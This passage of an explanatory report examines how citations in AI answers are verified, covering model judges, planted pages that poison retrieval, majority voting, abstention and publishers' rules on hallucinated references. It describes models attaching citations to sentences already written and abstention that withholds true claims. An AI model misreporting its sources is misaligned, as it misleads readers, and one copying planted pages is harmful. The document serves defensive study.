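Claim-support checkers split an answer into single statements, fetch the cited source, and have a language model judge whether the source supports each statement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook is on the right subject but defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails. A keyword check would probably have passed it.

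The judges can be wrong. Six language models supplied the reference labels for that benchmark, and they disagreed in 115 decisions about factual support and 263 about relevance. Disagreements about relevance most often arose when the source was on the right subject but contradicted the claim. Because the labels came from models, a high score measures agreement with other models, which may share the same mistakes. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single judge's verdict as uncertain. Known problems include a judge's preference for its own writing and its sensitivity to length.

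*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy, measured against human-checked answers. The questions did not test whether a paper supports a claim, but they give an idea of how well a model reads papers. If a model judging claim support were that accurate and its errors were independent, it would judge all ten statements in a ten-statement answer correctly between 22% (0.86¹⁰) and 82% (0.98¹⁰) of the time.

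Results also depend on how much of the source the judge sees. An abstract may omit the detail that supports a claim, so a judge given only the abstract may reject a good citation. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) starts with the abstract and moves on to passages from the full text only if the abstract is insufficient. Its test set was small and covered one field.

Checking that a source supports a claim doesn't show that the model got the claim from that source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved text and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage had produced the statement. This supports the suspicion that models sometimes choose a link to fit a sentence they have already written. The larger gap for readers is that a support check compares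 the answer with the cited page, so an answer copied from a planted page will pass.

### Are the sources independent and credible?

A reader can check whether sources are independent by tracing each one to its origin, as with Stoner's website and Wikipedia paragraph, but only if the sources show where the claim came from.

Checking dates can catch some false sources that other checks miss. Domain registration records can show that several sites are equally new, and archived copies show that a page existed by a certain day. The date printed on a page is weaker evidence because the page's author can choose it. An old domain proves little about a page on a platform where anyone can post. For example, the bixonimania posts and two of the fake stories about Xarumei appeared on long-established sites. Similar wording across sources suggests copying, but paraphrasing with a chatbot can hide it.

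Language models are poor judges of credibility when the only clue is a citation. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), seven models hallucinated more on average when a claim came with a citation, real or invented. The rate was highest when a true claim had an invented citation. The prestige of the supposed journal made no difference. In some conditions, invented citations lowered the hallucination rate for three of the models, including Claude (by 6.5 percentage points) and Llama (by 13.9), perhaps because the citation prompted closer scrutiny.

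### When voting among pages fails

One defence against planted pages is to have the model answer from each retrieved page separately and then combine the answers, for instance by majority vote. A false page can then affect only its own vote, however long or persuasive it is. Suppose a bridge is open, but a search returns five pages, two of them planted to say it is closed. If the other three say it is open, the majority vote gives the right answer, but it would give the wrong one if three of the five pages were planted.

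| Pages retrieved | Votes for "open" | Votes for "closed" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accurate, two false | 3 | 2 | Right |
| Two accurate, three false | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| Three accurate but only one mentions the bridge's status, two false | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

The vote works only if accurate pages on the question outnumber false ones. A data void may contain no accurate pages, in which case a single false page wins.

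Two false pages can also outvote three accurate ones because of ordinary reading errors. If the model extracts the right answer from each accurate page 80% of the time and otherwise finds no answer, all three accurate pages count in 51% of cases (0.8³). The vote is tied at two each in 38% of cases, and the false pages win in the remaining 10%.

Counting one vote per origin helps in the second case in the table. If one person wrote all three false pages, those pages share one vote and lose two to one. But if both accurate pages copied the council's traffic notice, they also share one vote, and the result is a tie. The system must then judge whether the council or an unknown website is the better source for the state of a bridge.

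Reading each page separately requires one model run per page, and it can miss answers that need facts from two pages. For example, one page might list the bridges on a route while another lists closures.

### Does the system abstain?

A system that declines to answer when its evidence is weak will repeat fewer falsehoods, but it will also withhold true claims that few people have written about. Suppose a chatbot faces 100 obscure claims, 90 true and 10 planted, and states only those with two independent sources. If 30 true claims and one planted claim meet that rule, the false share of what it states falls from 10% to about 3%, but it also withholds 60 true claims. Claude's refusal to describe Xarumei may have had the same drawback, since a real company with no outside coverage would look much the same.

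This trade-off applies to reference checkers too. The rule-based program in the tests by Kim and colleagues gave no verdict on 14% of references. Among the rest, it caught 99.2% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. When the team counted each missing verdict as "valid", the share caught fell to 82%. Most of the bad references it missed were therefore among the undecided ones, which someone has to check by hand.

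Models are especially likely to wrongly flag references to new papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of good references from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Reminding models of the date when their training data ended reduced these errors, mostly because the models then gave no verdict. That is better for a new paper's author than a false accusation, but the reader still doesn't know whether the reference is real.

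### Two false sources, five checks

The invented article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz and Stoner's press release fail at different points.

| Check | Invented article | Planted press release |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Fails, because no such article exists | Passes, because the page is online |
| Repetition | Uncertain; a model may keep naming Schleider, who works on the subject, but the page numbers should vary | Passes as long as the search returns the page |
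| Claim support | Cannot run, because there is no text to compare | Passes, because the page says that Stoner won |
| Independence and credibility | Finds no origin, though later papers may have copied the reference | Fails, because Stoner wrote both supporting texts |
| Abstention | A system that cites only works it has retrieved leaves it out | A system that requires two origins declines to name a champion |

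The outcomes are what each check should produce if it works properly, not results from a trial. If Google Scholar had created an entry for the invented article, a careless check of whether the article exists could pass it. The abstention rule that stops Stoner's claim would also suppress a true claim about a champion whom only the organiser had announced.

### Rules and their effects

arXiv has one of the strictest rules. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Hallucinated references count as such evidence. According to ETV Bharat (2026), one violation is enough, but a moderator must flag it, a section chair must confirm it, and the author may appeal. After the ban, a journal or conference must accept the author's papers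 before arXiv will take them. Human confirmation is essential, given how often automated checkers flag good references.

Dietterich argues that if the authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes several objections. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked how an author could verify a citation in a language that only a co-author reads. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, objected to a lasting penalty for a single lapse. His objection has some merit, since the peer-review requirement continues after the year ends. Another difficulty is that an author may have copied an invented reference from an index without using a chatbot.

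The available figures do not show whether the ban works, because they measure the number of papers, not the quality of their references. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv also began to limit submissions in October 2026, after they had doubled in two years. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counts 42,000 new papers that month. A test of the ban would compare the rate of unmatched references before and after May, ideally alongside the same comparison for another archive that introduced no such rule.

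Conferences have begun to screen papers for false citations. ICLR 2026, an AI conference, ran an automated checker and rejected papers without further review if they contained confirmed hallucinations, but the conference reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to Kim and colleagues. Badalova and Mayr note that ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them, even though these references had already passed peer review. ACL's check does not show whether the threat of rejection makes authors more careful.

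The *Lancet* audit recommends that journals run automated checks before peer review and screen papers they have already published. It also recommends adding information about reference integrity to article records and a category for fabricated references to research-integrity databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that fabrication rates were 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, so publishers could start with those. When the audit ended, publishers had acted on few of the affected papers.

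Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court to make a reasonable inquiry first, and Judge Castel relied on it when he fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. Charlotin's database has kept growing despite such penalties. This does not prove that penalties have no effect, because more people now use chatbots and more opponents and judges look for invented cases. Many of the people who cite invented cases represent themselves and have no law licence to lose.
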